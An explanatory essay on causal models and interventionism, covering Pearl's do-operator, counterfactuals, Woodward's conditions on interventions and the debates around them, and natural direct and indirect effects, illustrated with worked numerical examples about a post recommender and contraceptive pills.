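# Interventionist causation and causal influence diagrams for analysing agent incentives

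## What are causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals?

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system that can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed part of it. It lists the relevant quantities and shows which of them directly affect which others. Fuller models also give the functions that describe these effects. Epidemiologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers use causal models to distinguish causation from correlation. The models are based on interventionism, the idea that X causes Y when some suitable manipulation of X would change Y. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also causes a storm. The falling mercury predicts the storm but does not cause it, because forcing the mercury down would not start a storm.

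The geneticist Sewall Wright combined equations with diagrams of causes and effects in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl traces the idea of defining an effect by simulating an intervention on the equations to Haavelmo in 1943 and to Strotz and Wold in 1960. Pearl developed the version described below in the 1990s and surveyed it in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009). Many statisticians prefer another notation, potential outcomes, which comes from Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. *Causal Inference* (2025) compares the main frameworks and presents them as complementary and often translatable into one another.

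### Variables, arrows and functions

A variable is anything that can take more than one value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the machinery with a gas grill, whose gas level runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high) and whose igniter is either pressed (1) or not (0). Two of the equations are:

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Each equation has an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a directed acyclic graph, meaning that the connections are arrows and no path along them leads from a variable back to itself. Gas level and Igniter are the parents of Flame, and Meat cooked is one of Flame's descendants.

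The arrows show the direction of causation, which an equals sign does not. When the gas is on, we can rearrange the first equation as Igniter = Flame ÷ Gas level and the numbers will still be correct, but lighting the grill with a match does not press the igniter. The graph does not show everything in the equations, however, such as whether the flame depends on the product or the sum of its causes.

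Most of the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. An arrow from X to Y allows for a direct influence of any strength, however slight. To omit the arrow is to claim that X has no direct influence on Y, which, as Pearl stresses, is a much stronger claim.

Outside toy examples, a variable's listed causes rarely determine its value, so each variable also gets a noise term, which stands for all the influences on it that the modeller has left out. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each fixed by a function of its parents and its own noise term, with a probability distribution over the noise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the noise terms are independent of one another. This requires the graph to include any common causes of its variables. For example, if tiredness makes people quicker to anger and quicker to click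 on things, leaving it out of the graph would make the noise terms for anger and clicking correlated. When the noise terms are independent and the graph has no cycles, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its parents.

### A recommender in three variables

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their definition with a system that recommends posts to a user. The posts affect the user's opinion, and both affect whether the user clicks. A small version with invented numbers has three variables: D for the posts (0 if neutral, 1 if provocative), O for the user's state of mind (0 if calm, 1 if agitated) and U for the outcome (1 if the user clicks, 0 if not). The arrows run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U.

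| Posts | Chance that the user is agitated | Chance of a click if calm | Chance of a click if agitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (D=0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Provocative (D=1) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Provocative posts put calm users off slightly and draw agitated users in, and they also make agitation much more common.

A full structural causal model requires writing these chances as functions with noise. Let εᴼ and εᵁ be drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The user is agitated if εᴼ is below 0.2 when the posts are neutral, or below 0.7 when they are provocative. The user clicks if εᵁ is below the click probability in the table for those posts and that state of mind. We can think of a low εᴼ as an irritable temper and a low εᵁ as a readiness to click. For now, a fair coin flip, εᴰ, determines whether the posts are neutral or provocative.

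### Setting a variable and observing it

An intervention sets a variable's value, cutting its dependence on its usual causes and leaving the rest of the system's workings alone. In a structural causal model, an intervention is the operation do(X=x), which replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the noise distribution unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. For example, pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it to get a low flame is in effect do(Flame=1). The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays where the knob set it.

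Applied to the recommender, do(D=0) replaces the coin with the constant 0. A fifth of users are then agitated and the rest calm, so the expected number of clicks per user is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34.

Under do(D=1) the same sum gives

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62.

Switching from neutral to provocative posts therefore causes an average gain of 0.28 clicks per user.

Both sums use the table's figures unchanged after the intervention. This assumes modularity, which means that one variable's function can be replaced without changing the others. Economists had earlier used the term "autonomous" equations for much the same idea. If users learned that somebody had manipulated their feed and began to click out of spite, the click function would change along with the posts, and the figure of 0.62 would be wrong. How far real systems satisfy modularity is disputed, and it depends partly on which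 variables one picks. The definition of do(X=x) also doesn't specify what would count as carrying it out in the world, so the philosopher James Woodward adds explicit conditions on the manipulation.

Observing that X=x is a different matter from setting it. An observed value carries information about its own causes, and through them about their other effects; a value imposed from outside carries none. For D the distinction makes no difference, because the coin affects nothing except the posts, and users who happen to see provocative posts click at the same rate of 0.62 as users on whom somebody has imposed them. For O it does. Among users whom one observes to be agitated, 78% have been looking at provocative posts (0.35 out of 0.45), and their click rate is

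(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.73.

Now suppose that someone could agitate every user directly, whatever they had been reading. Half of them would have neutral posts in front of them and half provocative ones, and the click rate under do(O=1) would be

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

The observed rate is higher because the posts are a common cause of agitation and clicking. An analyst who compared agitated with calm users in the raw data would find a gap of about 0.46 in their click rates, but the effect of agitation is 0.40. The analyst could recover 0.40 from the same data by comparing users within each kind of post and averaging over the two kinds, but would need to know already that D is the only common cause. Pearl states the general principle that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption".

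The direction of an arrow matters just as much as a common cause. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a sprinkler that is on half the time and grass that is healthy in 90% of cases when the sprinkler is on and in 10% when it is off. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 0.9, but transplanting healthy grass into the lawn leaves it at 0.5, because the grass does not affect the sprinkler. Data on how often the two occur together fit an arrow in either direction equally well, so ruling one out requires knowing how sprinklers work.

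### Three levels of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sets out a hierarchy with two gaps, the lower of which is between seeing and doing.

At the level of association, we ask what we can infer from an observation, such as how likely a user is to click given that they are agitated. Shop records are enough to establish that people who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss. At the level of intervention, we ask what an action, such as doubling the price of toothpaste, would cause. Past sales do not settle this, because whatever raised the price before may also have affected sales. At the level of counterfactuals, we ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what actually happened. For example, would a user who saw a provocative post (D=1) and clicked (U=1) also have clicked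 if the post had been neutral (D=0)? The probability that they would have is P(U₀=1 | D=1, U=1), where U₀ is the value U would have taken under do(D=0).

A model that answers questions at one level can also answer those at the levels below it, but not necessarily those above. Pearl argues that knowing the effects of interventions isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions, because nobody can re-run a drug trial on the patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. Each level also requires more assumptions than the one below, as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) makes explicit. A joint probability distribution is enough for association, but interventions require a graph whose arrows reflect real causal relationships, and counterfactuals require the functions that relate each variable to its causes.

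Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse because both involve setting a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a patient who has not recovered. If doctors intervened to give the patient the drug, and the patient then failed to recover, the probability of recovery given all of that is trivially zero. In the counterfactual case, the failure to recover is evidence about the actual world, before the imagined intervention, and the probability that the drug would have helped is not trivial. The failure makes it less likely that the patient had the drug and more likely that the patient has a weak immune system, and both affect the answer.

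### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual calculation has to account for the evidence before applying the intervention. Its three steps are usually called abduction, action and prediction. For example, we might want to know whether a user who saw a provocative post, became agitated and clicked would also have clicked if the post had been neutral.

1. *Update the noise.* Agitation after a provocative post means that εᴼ was below 0.7, and the click of an agitated user means that εᵁ was below 0.8. Within those limits every value remains equally likely.
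2. *Intervene.* Replace the function for D with the constant 0.
3. *Predict.* With neutral posts this user would have been agitated only if εᴼ was below 0.2, which now has probability 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 2/7. An agitated user would then have clicked with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and a calm one with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. The answer is 2/7 × 0.625 + 5/7 × 0.375 ≈ 0.45.

The corresponding figure for a user we know nothing about is 0.34. But we know this user clicked, which is evidence of a general readiness to click that they would have had whichever posts they saw. Their agitation also affects the figure, because it rules out the calmest temperaments.

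The result depends on how the model represents noise. In the functions above, a single number, εᵁ, governs a user's clicking under all conditions. One could instead give each user a separate, independent draw for every combination of posts and state of mind, and do the same for agitation. This would not change any figure in the table or the effect of any intervention. But the user's past behaviour would carry no information about the neutral case, and the answer would fall from 0.45 to 0.34. No experiment on posts, opinions and clicks could distinguish the two versions.

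If we know only the probabilities and have no agreed functions, we can often give only a range for the probability of a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ted, who developed lung cancer after being exposed to asbestos. In his population, 11% of people with exposure and 6% of people without it develop the disease. The probability that Ted would not have developed cancer without the asbestos could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1. American civil courts ask whether that probability is greater than one half, which these figures are not enough to determine.

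### Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals

The counterfactuals so far set a variable to a stated value, such as D=0. A nested counterfactual is the value Y would take if X were set to the value it would have had under a different choice, with everything else unchanged. In the recommender example, this could be how often users would click on neutral posts if they were in the state of mind that provocative posts would have produced.

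O₁ is the opinion a user would have under do(D=1), and U(d, o) is whether the user would click with posts set to d and opinion set to o. The quantity we want is U(0, O₁), in which the hypothetical change in the posts affects clicks only through the user's opinion. Everitt and colleagues write such expressions with stacked subscripts, but the meaning is the same.

One computes it by taking the possible values of the inner variable one at a time. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) contains a proof that any nested counterfactual can be unpacked into ordinary ones along these lines. Here the probability of a click is the probability that O₁=1 and U(0, 1)=1, plus the probability that O₁=0 and U(0, 0)=1. Because the noise behind opinion is independent of the noise behind clicking, each of these is a simple product:

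0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44.

That is 0.10 more than neutral posts would get from users in the state of mind that neutral posts produce. This figure, unlike the 0.45 for the single user, is the same under both ways of writing the noise, as long as the noise terms for opinion and clicking are independent.

This quantity is still peculiar because expressions of this kind combine two incompatible settings of the same variable, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out. A user who sees neutral posts has the state of mind that goes with them, but O₁ belongs to a world in which the posts were provocative.

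An agent is a system that chooses its actions in pursuit of some goal. Carey models agents with tools like these because the properties people want agents to have are often causal. Calling an agent controllable, for example, presumably means that its overseer's instructions have some effect on what it does.

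## How does Woodward define causation by interventions?

Some ways of changing X would change Y even if X had no effect on Y. An account that explains causation by manipulation therefore has to specify which manipulations count. Older accounts relied on human action, which James Woodward replaced with a list of causal conditions in *Making Things Happen* (2003).

### Agency theories

R. G. Collingwood and Douglas Gasking had tied causation to manipulation by the 1950s, and Georg Henrik von Wright published an influential version of this idea in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*, von Wright held that calling p the cause of q means that I could bring about q if I could do p.

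Peter Menzies and Huw Price stated the idea more precisely in 1993. In their account, an event A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. If people moved a barometer needle by free choice, for example, its position should no longer predict storms. They wanted to explain causation in terms of something that is not itself causal. They argued that we all know from early childhood what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another, and that we can have this experience without already having a concept of cause.

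One difficulty is that many causes are beyond human control. Menzies and Price discuss the claim that friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Nobody can move the plates, but seismologists can manipulate models of them, and Menzies and Price held that the real case resembles the model in its intrinsic features. Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability* that small models often leave out processes that matter at full scale. A model resembles the earthquake in the relevant way only if the same causes are at work in both, so the theory relies on the notion of causation it set out to explain. It is also hard to say what human action would have achieved in the very early universe, which was too hot for atoms to exist.

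A second difficulty is that free actions can mislead. An experimenter might look up the air pressure and then freely choose to set the needle to match, in which case the needle would still predict storms. Or a doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because they expect to. In both cases the correlation remains under a free action, although the needle doesn't cause storms and the drug doesn't cause recovery.

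The two approaches may be closer than this suggests. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, argues that Woodward exaggerates the difference, but accepts that the 1993 account lacked some elements that Woodward rightly stresses. Popa, in *Causation in Contemporary Perspective*, places von Wright closer to Woodward than to the agency theorists, because von Wright modelled causal relations on controlled experiments and used counterfactuals to handle causes that nobody can manipulate.

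### Four conditions on an intervention

Woodward's solution is to describe the causal properties that a manipulation needs, whoever or whatever carries it out. An intervention I is always an intervention on one variable, X, with respect to another, Y. The encyclopedia entry lists four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
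3. I is not itself an effect of anything that influences Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves all the other causes of Y as they were, except those on the route from I through X to Y.

The recommender example shows why each is necessary. Suppose an experimenter wants to measure the effect of agitation on clicking, which is 0.40 in the model. The experimenter plans to agitate some users, calm others and compare their click rates.

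An experimenter who only nudges people's moods breaks the first condition, because the posts still influence those moods too. The gap will then exceed 0.40, as it does in the raw data. An experimenter who agitates people with a flashing banner may break the second condition, because the banner may also draw their attention to the link. Clicks would then rise even if agitation had no effect, as with the doctor's useless drug.

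The third condition fails if the experimenter looks at each screen first, then agitates the users who have provocative posts and calms those who have neutral ones. The agitated users click at a rate of 0.8 and the calm ones at 0.3. This gap of 0.5 includes the posts' own influence on clicking. The experimenter who sets the barometer to match the air pressure makes the same mistake.

The fourth condition would be violated if the experimenter agitated everybody on Monday and compared their clicks with Sunday's, and the site happened to enlarge its links that Monday. Neither change caused the other, but the comparison would attribute to agitation some clicks that the larger links produced. The 2003 book expresses this condition in statistical terms. Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* summarises it as requiring that an intervention be statistically independent of every cause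 of Y that is not on a path through X.

None of the four conditions mentions people, so a process that involves no living thing can meet them all. Scientists often call such cases natural experiments.

The first condition is also stricter than many good experiments require. If researchers give people random amounts of extra money, the recipients still have their other income. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied manipulations like this, known as "soft" interventions, which add a new influence on X without removing the old ones. Such experiments are still informative, because researchers can compare people by how much extra money they received instead of by their total income.

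### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward uses interventions to define several kinds of cause. X is a *total cause* of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. The recommender's posts are a total cause of clicking, since switching from neutral to provocative posts raises the click rate.

X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probabilities by any amount while further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. In the recommender, the set contains the posts, the user's state of mind and the click. If we hold the user's state of mind at calm, showing provocative posts lowers the chance of a click from 0.3 to 0.2, so the posts are a direct cause of clicking relative to this set.

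Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the set. Suppose that posts influence calm and agitated users only through their headlines. If we add a variable for the headline and hold it fixed, changing the rest of the post makes no difference. The posts are then no longer a direct cause, even though only the set of variables has changed. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, finds it natural to suppose that there are always further steps between a cause and its effect. If so, no cause is direct in an absolute sense.

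X is a *contributing cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables, if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables off that chain are held fixed. This definition is for cases in which X influences Y by several routes that offset one another. The standard example comes from Germund Hesslow, who pointed out in 1976 that contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots) but also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. With some invented figures, the two influences cancel exactly:

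| | Chance of pregnancy | Thrombosis risk if not pregnant | Thrombosis risk if pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 0.5 | 2 in 1,000 | 12 in 1,000 |
| Pill | 0.1 | 6 in 1,000 | 16 in 1,000 |

Without the pill, the overall risk per thousand women is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7. With it, the risk is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 16 = 7. Giving women the pill would not change how many develop thrombosis, so the pill is not a total cause of thrombosis. But if we hold pregnancy fixed at either "yes" or "no", the pill adds 4 cases per thousand, so it is a direct cause relative to these three variables and also a contributing cause.

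To isolate the route through pregnancy, we would need a variable on the direct route that we could hold fixed. If the pill promotes clotting through a chemical in the blood, for example, we could keep that chemical at a constant level. The pill would then affect thrombosis only by preventing pregnancies, which would make thrombosis less likely.

Exact cancellation would be a fluke, but it matters for anyone who wants to define causation by correlation. In Hesslow's case, the pill and thrombosis are uncorrelated, although each is correlated with pregnancy. Papineau's discussion implies that someone using the usual rules for inferring causes from correlations would conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy.

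Laboratory experiments often combine interventions like this. A gene may produce a trait while a backup gene stays inactive, ready to take over if the first fails. A geneticist who switches off only the first gene will see no change in the trait. To find out what the first gene does, the geneticist has to switch it off while keeping the backup inactive.

The definitions can also distinguish models that fit the same observations. Take these two equations, in which e₁ and e₂ are noise terms:

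Y = aX + e₁

Z = bX + cY + e₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + (ce₁ + e₂), in which Y does not appear. Paired with the first equation, this rewritten equation gives the same values of X, Y and Z as the original second equation does. But the original pair implies that an intervention on Y would change Z, while the rewritten pair implies that it would not. For an interventionist, the correct pair is the one that correctly describes what would happen to Z under that intervention.

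Woodward's definition has been criticised for making causation depend on the chosen set of variables. Adding pregnancy to a model that contained only the pill and thrombosis turns the pill from a non-cause into a contributing cause. Michael Strevens argued that this makes causation relative to one's perspective. Woodward replied in 2008 that X is a contributing cause outright if it is one relative to at least one suitable set of variables. Strevens was not satisfied, and the debate has continued, with *Interventionism Defended* replying on Woodward's behalf. According to Papineau, the remaining problem is that Woodward relies on assumptions he can never fully discharge. Even with pregnancy held fixed, the pill might affect thrombosis by two further routes that cancel out, in which case the experiment would show no effect. Anyone relying on the result has to assume that there are no such cancelling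 routes.

### Interventions on models and interventions in the world

Pearl's do(X=x) is an operation on a model, and Pearl does not require that anything could bring the change about. Woodward calls this a "setting" intervention. An intervention in Woodward's own sense is a cause in the world, with a history and possible side effects, and it may not be the kind of manipulation we wanted. Causal influence diagrams use Pearl's operation. Woodward's conditions matter when someone wants to carry out that operation on an actual recommender and its users.

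Woodward also sees a difficulty in using Pearl's operation to define causation. The operation leaves intact any mechanism by which X affects Y, so anyone who used it to define "X causes Y" would be assuming that we already know what it is for X to affect Y. This is why Woodward's four conditions do not mention the connection between X and Y.

Pearl and Woodward also measure effects differently. Pearl uses "causal effect" for the whole distribution of Y under do(X=x), which reflects the other causes of Y as well as X. Woodward prefers to compare Y under two settings of X in the same circumstances. For provocative posts, Pearl's effect corresponds to the click rate of 0.62, and Woodward's to the gain of 0.28 over neutral posts.

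### Is the definition circular?

An obvious objection is that Woodward's account is circular, because it explains causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causation. The encyclopedia entry concedes that the account is even more circular than critics have said, since an intervention must both cause X and meet several other causal conditions. Woodward therefore gives up Menzies and Price's aim of reducing causation to something else.

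Woodward argues that the circle is harmless. To decide whether a manipulation of agitation counts as an intervention with respect to clicking, the experimenter needs to know how the manipulation is related to agitation, to the posts and to any other causes of clicking, but not whether agitation causes clicking, which is the question at issue. If people had to know the answer before they could recognise a proper experiment, they could never learn from experiments, and they plainly do.

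The definition is also informative enough that some philosophers dispute what it implies. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the failure is a cause of the death under this definition, because an intervention that made the gardener water the plant would have saved it. These philosophers hold that a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous physical process that transfers something like energy or momentum. No such process runs from the gardener's inaction to the plant, so they deny that the inaction caused the death.

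Woodward's defence works better if his theory is an account of how we find causes than if it is a definition of "cause". Each test of a causal claim relies on other causal claims, which are in turn claims about further interventions, so we never reach a non-causal fact. In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) concludes that the theory is viciously circular as a definition. But Strandin keeps part of it as a sufficient condition for causation, and argues that this part helps explain why we can learn things from manipulating objects that we would not learn from watching them.

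### What if nobody could carry out the intervention?

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but we cannot change the moon's gravity. Perhaps no physically possible process could change it and meet the four conditions. Moving the moon would presumably take another massive object, which would also pull on the sea directly and so break the second condition.

For Woodward, an intervention can be physically impossible, as long as we can describe it coherently and use a well-supported theory to work out what would follow. For example, we can use Newton's theory to calculate the tides for a moon in any position, so the claim that the moon causes the tides stands. Nancy Cartwright objects that the account ties the concept of cause to a single test, so that the concept cannot apply where the test cannot be used. Woodward similarly replies that a causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention,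 and that people can have good evidence for it, including purely observational evidence, without intervening.

Some causal claims still fail under this definition. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin reject claims about causes that cannot be manipulated even in principle, and proposed examples include race and species. Woodward imagines a variable that describes an animal as a lizard, a kitten or a raven. We have no coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten, so being a raven would not count as a cause of being black, although the genes and chemical pathways that produce the bird's pigment would.

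People who find it obvious that being a raven can make a bird black may prefer to drop the requirement that interventions be possible, and let us set any variable in any equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* reports that Alexander Reutlinger takes this view, and suggests imagining a small miracle that sets X. But setting variables in equations does not show which way causation runs. As the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* points out, we could equally well write the law with the tides as the input and the moon's pull as the output. We could then calculate how the pull would differ if we "set" the tides, even though the tides do not cause the moon's gravity.

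Entangled particles give another reason to keep the requirement. A conservation law links the spins of two such particles, so changing one spin in the equations changes the other. However, physicists commonly take certain theorems to show that nobody could use one particle to manipulate the other, and most deny that the relationship is causal. Woodward's version is compatible with this view, although philosophers still dispute the case.

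Woodward's work is less clear about what follows when an intervention really is impossible, and Baumgartner finds two different answers in it. On the most plausible reading of the 2003 definition, X causes Y only if an intervention on X is possible, so the claim that X causes Y is false when no intervention is possible. In a 2008 paper, Woodward instead describes such claims as illegitimate or ill-defined. Baumgartner tests both answers on the claim that every variable causes itself. Nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself, because any change to the "cause" is already a change to the "effect". The claim should come out false, and it does under the 2003 definition, but the 2008 answer makes it meaningless.

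### What makes the counterfactuals true?

Stathis Psillos has raised a different worry, about interventions that never take place. Researchers who carry out an experiment can see what happens to Y, but if no one carries it out, something must still make it true or false that Y would have changed. Psillos argues that this requires laws of nature. If he is right, the laws may explain causation, and experiments may only provide evidence for the laws.

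The encyclopedia entry has a reply to objections of this kind. Suppose patients with some disease would be more likely to recover if doctors gave them a certain drug. We can reasonably expect a scientific explanation of this, perhaps in terms of the drug's chemistry. But the explanation may not avoid counterfactuals altogether, since laws and mechanisms may themselves involve claims about what would happen under other conditions. Philosophers have not settled whether laws can be described without such claims. This reply weakens the objection, but Woodward still lacks a general account of why some interventionist counterfactuals are true and others false. In *Interventionism and the Missing Metaphysics*, Woodward (2014) answers critics of this gap and questions some of the ways metaphysicians argue for filling it.

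In *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism*, Woodward (2014) goes further and presents the whole account as a contribution to methodology rather than a theory of what causation ultimately is. We should then judge it by whether it helps people state causal claims clearly and test them well. For example, treating a causal claim as a prediction about a possible experiment makes it easier to see why some ways of analysing observational data are more reliable than others. On this view, the circularity matters much less, because a method can use some causal knowledge to obtain more.

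Papineau also wants a metaphysical account of causation. He asks what causation must be like if researchers can infer it from correlations, as epidemiologists and economists often do. He answers that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws whose noise terms are independent of one another. These systems look like the structural causal models described earlier, but Papineau uses them to explain what gives the arrows their direction.

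In his example, weight and anxiety both affect blood pressure. We can rearrange the equations so that blood pressure determines weight and anxiety instead. The rewritten equations are equally accurate, but their noise terms are no longer independent, because the original noise in blood pressure now appears in all of them. We can therefore rule them out by testing whether the noise terms are independent, without mentioning interventions. The same test rules out the rewritten equation for Z above, since e₁ appears both in its noise term and in the one for Y.

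Papineau regards interventions as a technical way of expressing the simpler idea that X's influence on Y is the correlation that remains once we hold Y's other causes fixed. He adds that people's ordinary choices often don't meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention. Hesslow's pill is no problem for Papineau's account, because the laws connect the pill to thrombosis by two routes whether or not a correlation appears.

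Papineau's account also has difficulties. He acknowledges that one can sometimes construct systems of equations that have independent noise terms but do not match the real causes. He excludes them with further requirements, such as that the equations must express genuine laws and fit into larger systems of the same kind. He also needs the laws to be deterministic, but most interpretations of quantum mechanics say they are not. He responds that, outside carefully controlled experiments on entangled particles, the world produces the same patterns of correlation as it would if the laws were deterministic.

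## How do direct, indirect and path-specific effects differ?

Switching the recommender from neutral to provocative posts raises the click rate from 0.34 to 0.62. Part of this total effect of 0.28 may come from the posts themselves, and part from the agitation they cause. To separate the two, we have to imagine changing the posts while the user's state of mind stays the same. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, trace the different definitions of a direct effect to different ideas of what "the same" means. We could put every user in one chosen state of mind, or leave each user in the state of mind they would have had with neutral posts.

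### Controlled direct effects

The controlled direct effect is the change in Y from changing X while we hold the variables in between at a stated value. In the recommender, with the state of mind held at o, it is

CDE(o) = E[U(1, o)] − E[U(0, o)],

where E stands for the average over users. It answers the question of how provocative posts would change clicking if every user were in state of mind o. For calm users the effect is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and for agitated users it is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. There is one controlled direct effect for each value of o, and here they have opposite signs.

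For a yes-or-no outcome such as a click, the posts are a direct cause in Woodward's sense if and only if the controlled direct effect is non-zero for at least one o. If the outcome had more than two values, provocative posts might make it more variable without changing its average. They would then be a direct cause even if every average controlled direct effect were zero, because Woodward counts changes in the outcome's probabilities as well as in its average. Knowing that the posts are a direct cause doesn't tell us whether they encourage or discourage clicking.

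Controlled effects are useful to someone who can set the variable between the cause and the outcome. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. The aspirin may alter how well the drug works. Doctors deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during the treatment need to know the drug's effect with and without it.

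### Natural direct and indirect effects

Now suppose the manufacturer finds a way to stop the drug from causing headaches and wants to know whether the new version will still work. Patients will still take aspirin for other reasons, in different amounts, so calculating the drug's effect at one fixed aspirin dose is not enough. The manufacturer needs to know what effect the drug would have if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

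James Robins and Sander Greenland defined this kind of effect in 1992 and called it the "pure" direct effect. Pearl's name for it, the natural direct effect, is now more common. It is the change in Y from changing X with the variable in between left at its baseline value:

NDE = E[U(1, O₀)] − E[U(0, O₀)].

In the recommender, the natural direct effect is how much provocative posts would change the click rate if users' moods did not react to them. A fifth of users would be agitated, as with neutral posts, so the first term is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The second term is the ordinary click rate for neutral posts, 0.34. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.32 − 0.34 = −0.02.

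We can also calculate it as an average of the two controlled effects, weighted by how common each state of mind is at baseline: 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.02. If neutral posts left a quarter of users agitated instead of a fifth, the weighted average would be zero. The posts would still be a direct cause of clicking in Woodward's sense, because neither controlled effect would have changed.

An indirect effect has no controlled version. To isolate it, we would have to switch off the arrow from the posts to clicking, and there is no variable on that arrow to hold fixed. Pearl instead leaves the posts alone and moves the user's state of mind. The natural indirect effect is the change in Y from moving only the variable in between, as X would have moved it:

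NIE = E[U(0, O₁)] − E[U(0, O₀)].

The natural indirect effect measures how much clicking would change if users still saw neutral posts but became as agitated as provocative posts would have made them. The first term is the nested counterfactual worked out earlier, 0.44, so the effect is 0.44 − 0.34 = 0.10.

The same method works for Hesslow's contraceptive pill. Without the pill, 7 women in 1,000 develop thrombosis. If these women did not take the pill but became pregnant as rarely as women who take it, the figure would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3, so the natural indirect effect is −4 per thousand. The natural direct effect is +4, and the two cancel. We can therefore calculate the effect through pregnancy without finding a chemical on the other route and holding it constant.

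Natural effects often correspond to practical choices. A firm deciding whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. A firm deciding whether to bluff, so that the competitor reacts to a decision the firm has not taken, needs to know the natural indirect effect. In Pearl's hiring example, the natural direct effect is how the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is how the hiring of men would change if men had the same spread of qualifications as women. Reducing prejudice among employers addresses the direct effect, and reforming education addresses the indirect one.

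In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to a lecturer who might put a lecture online. They consider what the test results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were the same as if it had gone online. They use such indirect effects to define what an agent has an incentive to control.

### Why the parts do not add up

The natural direct and indirect effects in the recommender sum to −0.02 + 0.10 = 0.08, well short of the total effect of 0.28. The four possible click rates show where the rest is:

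| | State of mind as under neutral posts | State of mind as under provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Provocative posts | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Switching the posts moves us from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The natural direct effect is the step down the left column, and the natural indirect effect is the step along the top row. Both start from the top left, so neither includes the bottom-right case, where users agitated by provocative posts are shown provocative posts.

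That combination matters because the posts and the user's mood interact. Agitation raises the chance of a click by 0.2 when the posts are neutral and by 0.6 when they are provocative. Provocative posts agitate an extra half of all users. The natural indirect effect is calculated with neutral posts, so it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. When the posts actually change, the extra agitation adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the difference between these two figures is the missing 0.20.

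Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin does nothing by itself. The patient recovers with the treatment and does not recover without it, so the total effect is as large as it can be. But the natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is zero because the aspirin does nothing without the drug.

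A decomposition that always holds uses the reverse indirect effect. We start with provocative posts, keep them in place, and let only the user's state of mind return to what it would be with neutral posts. In the table this is a step to the left along the bottom row:

0.32 − 0.62 = −0.30.

The total effect equals the natural direct effect minus this reverse indirect effect:

0.28 = −0.02 − (−0.30).

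We could also go along the top row of the table and then down the right-hand column, which gives 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28. Robins and colleagues list both decompositions, and call the 0.30 the "total" indirect effect and the 0.10 the "pure" one. The two decompositions differ only in whether they count the interaction of 0.20 as part of the indirect or the direct effect.

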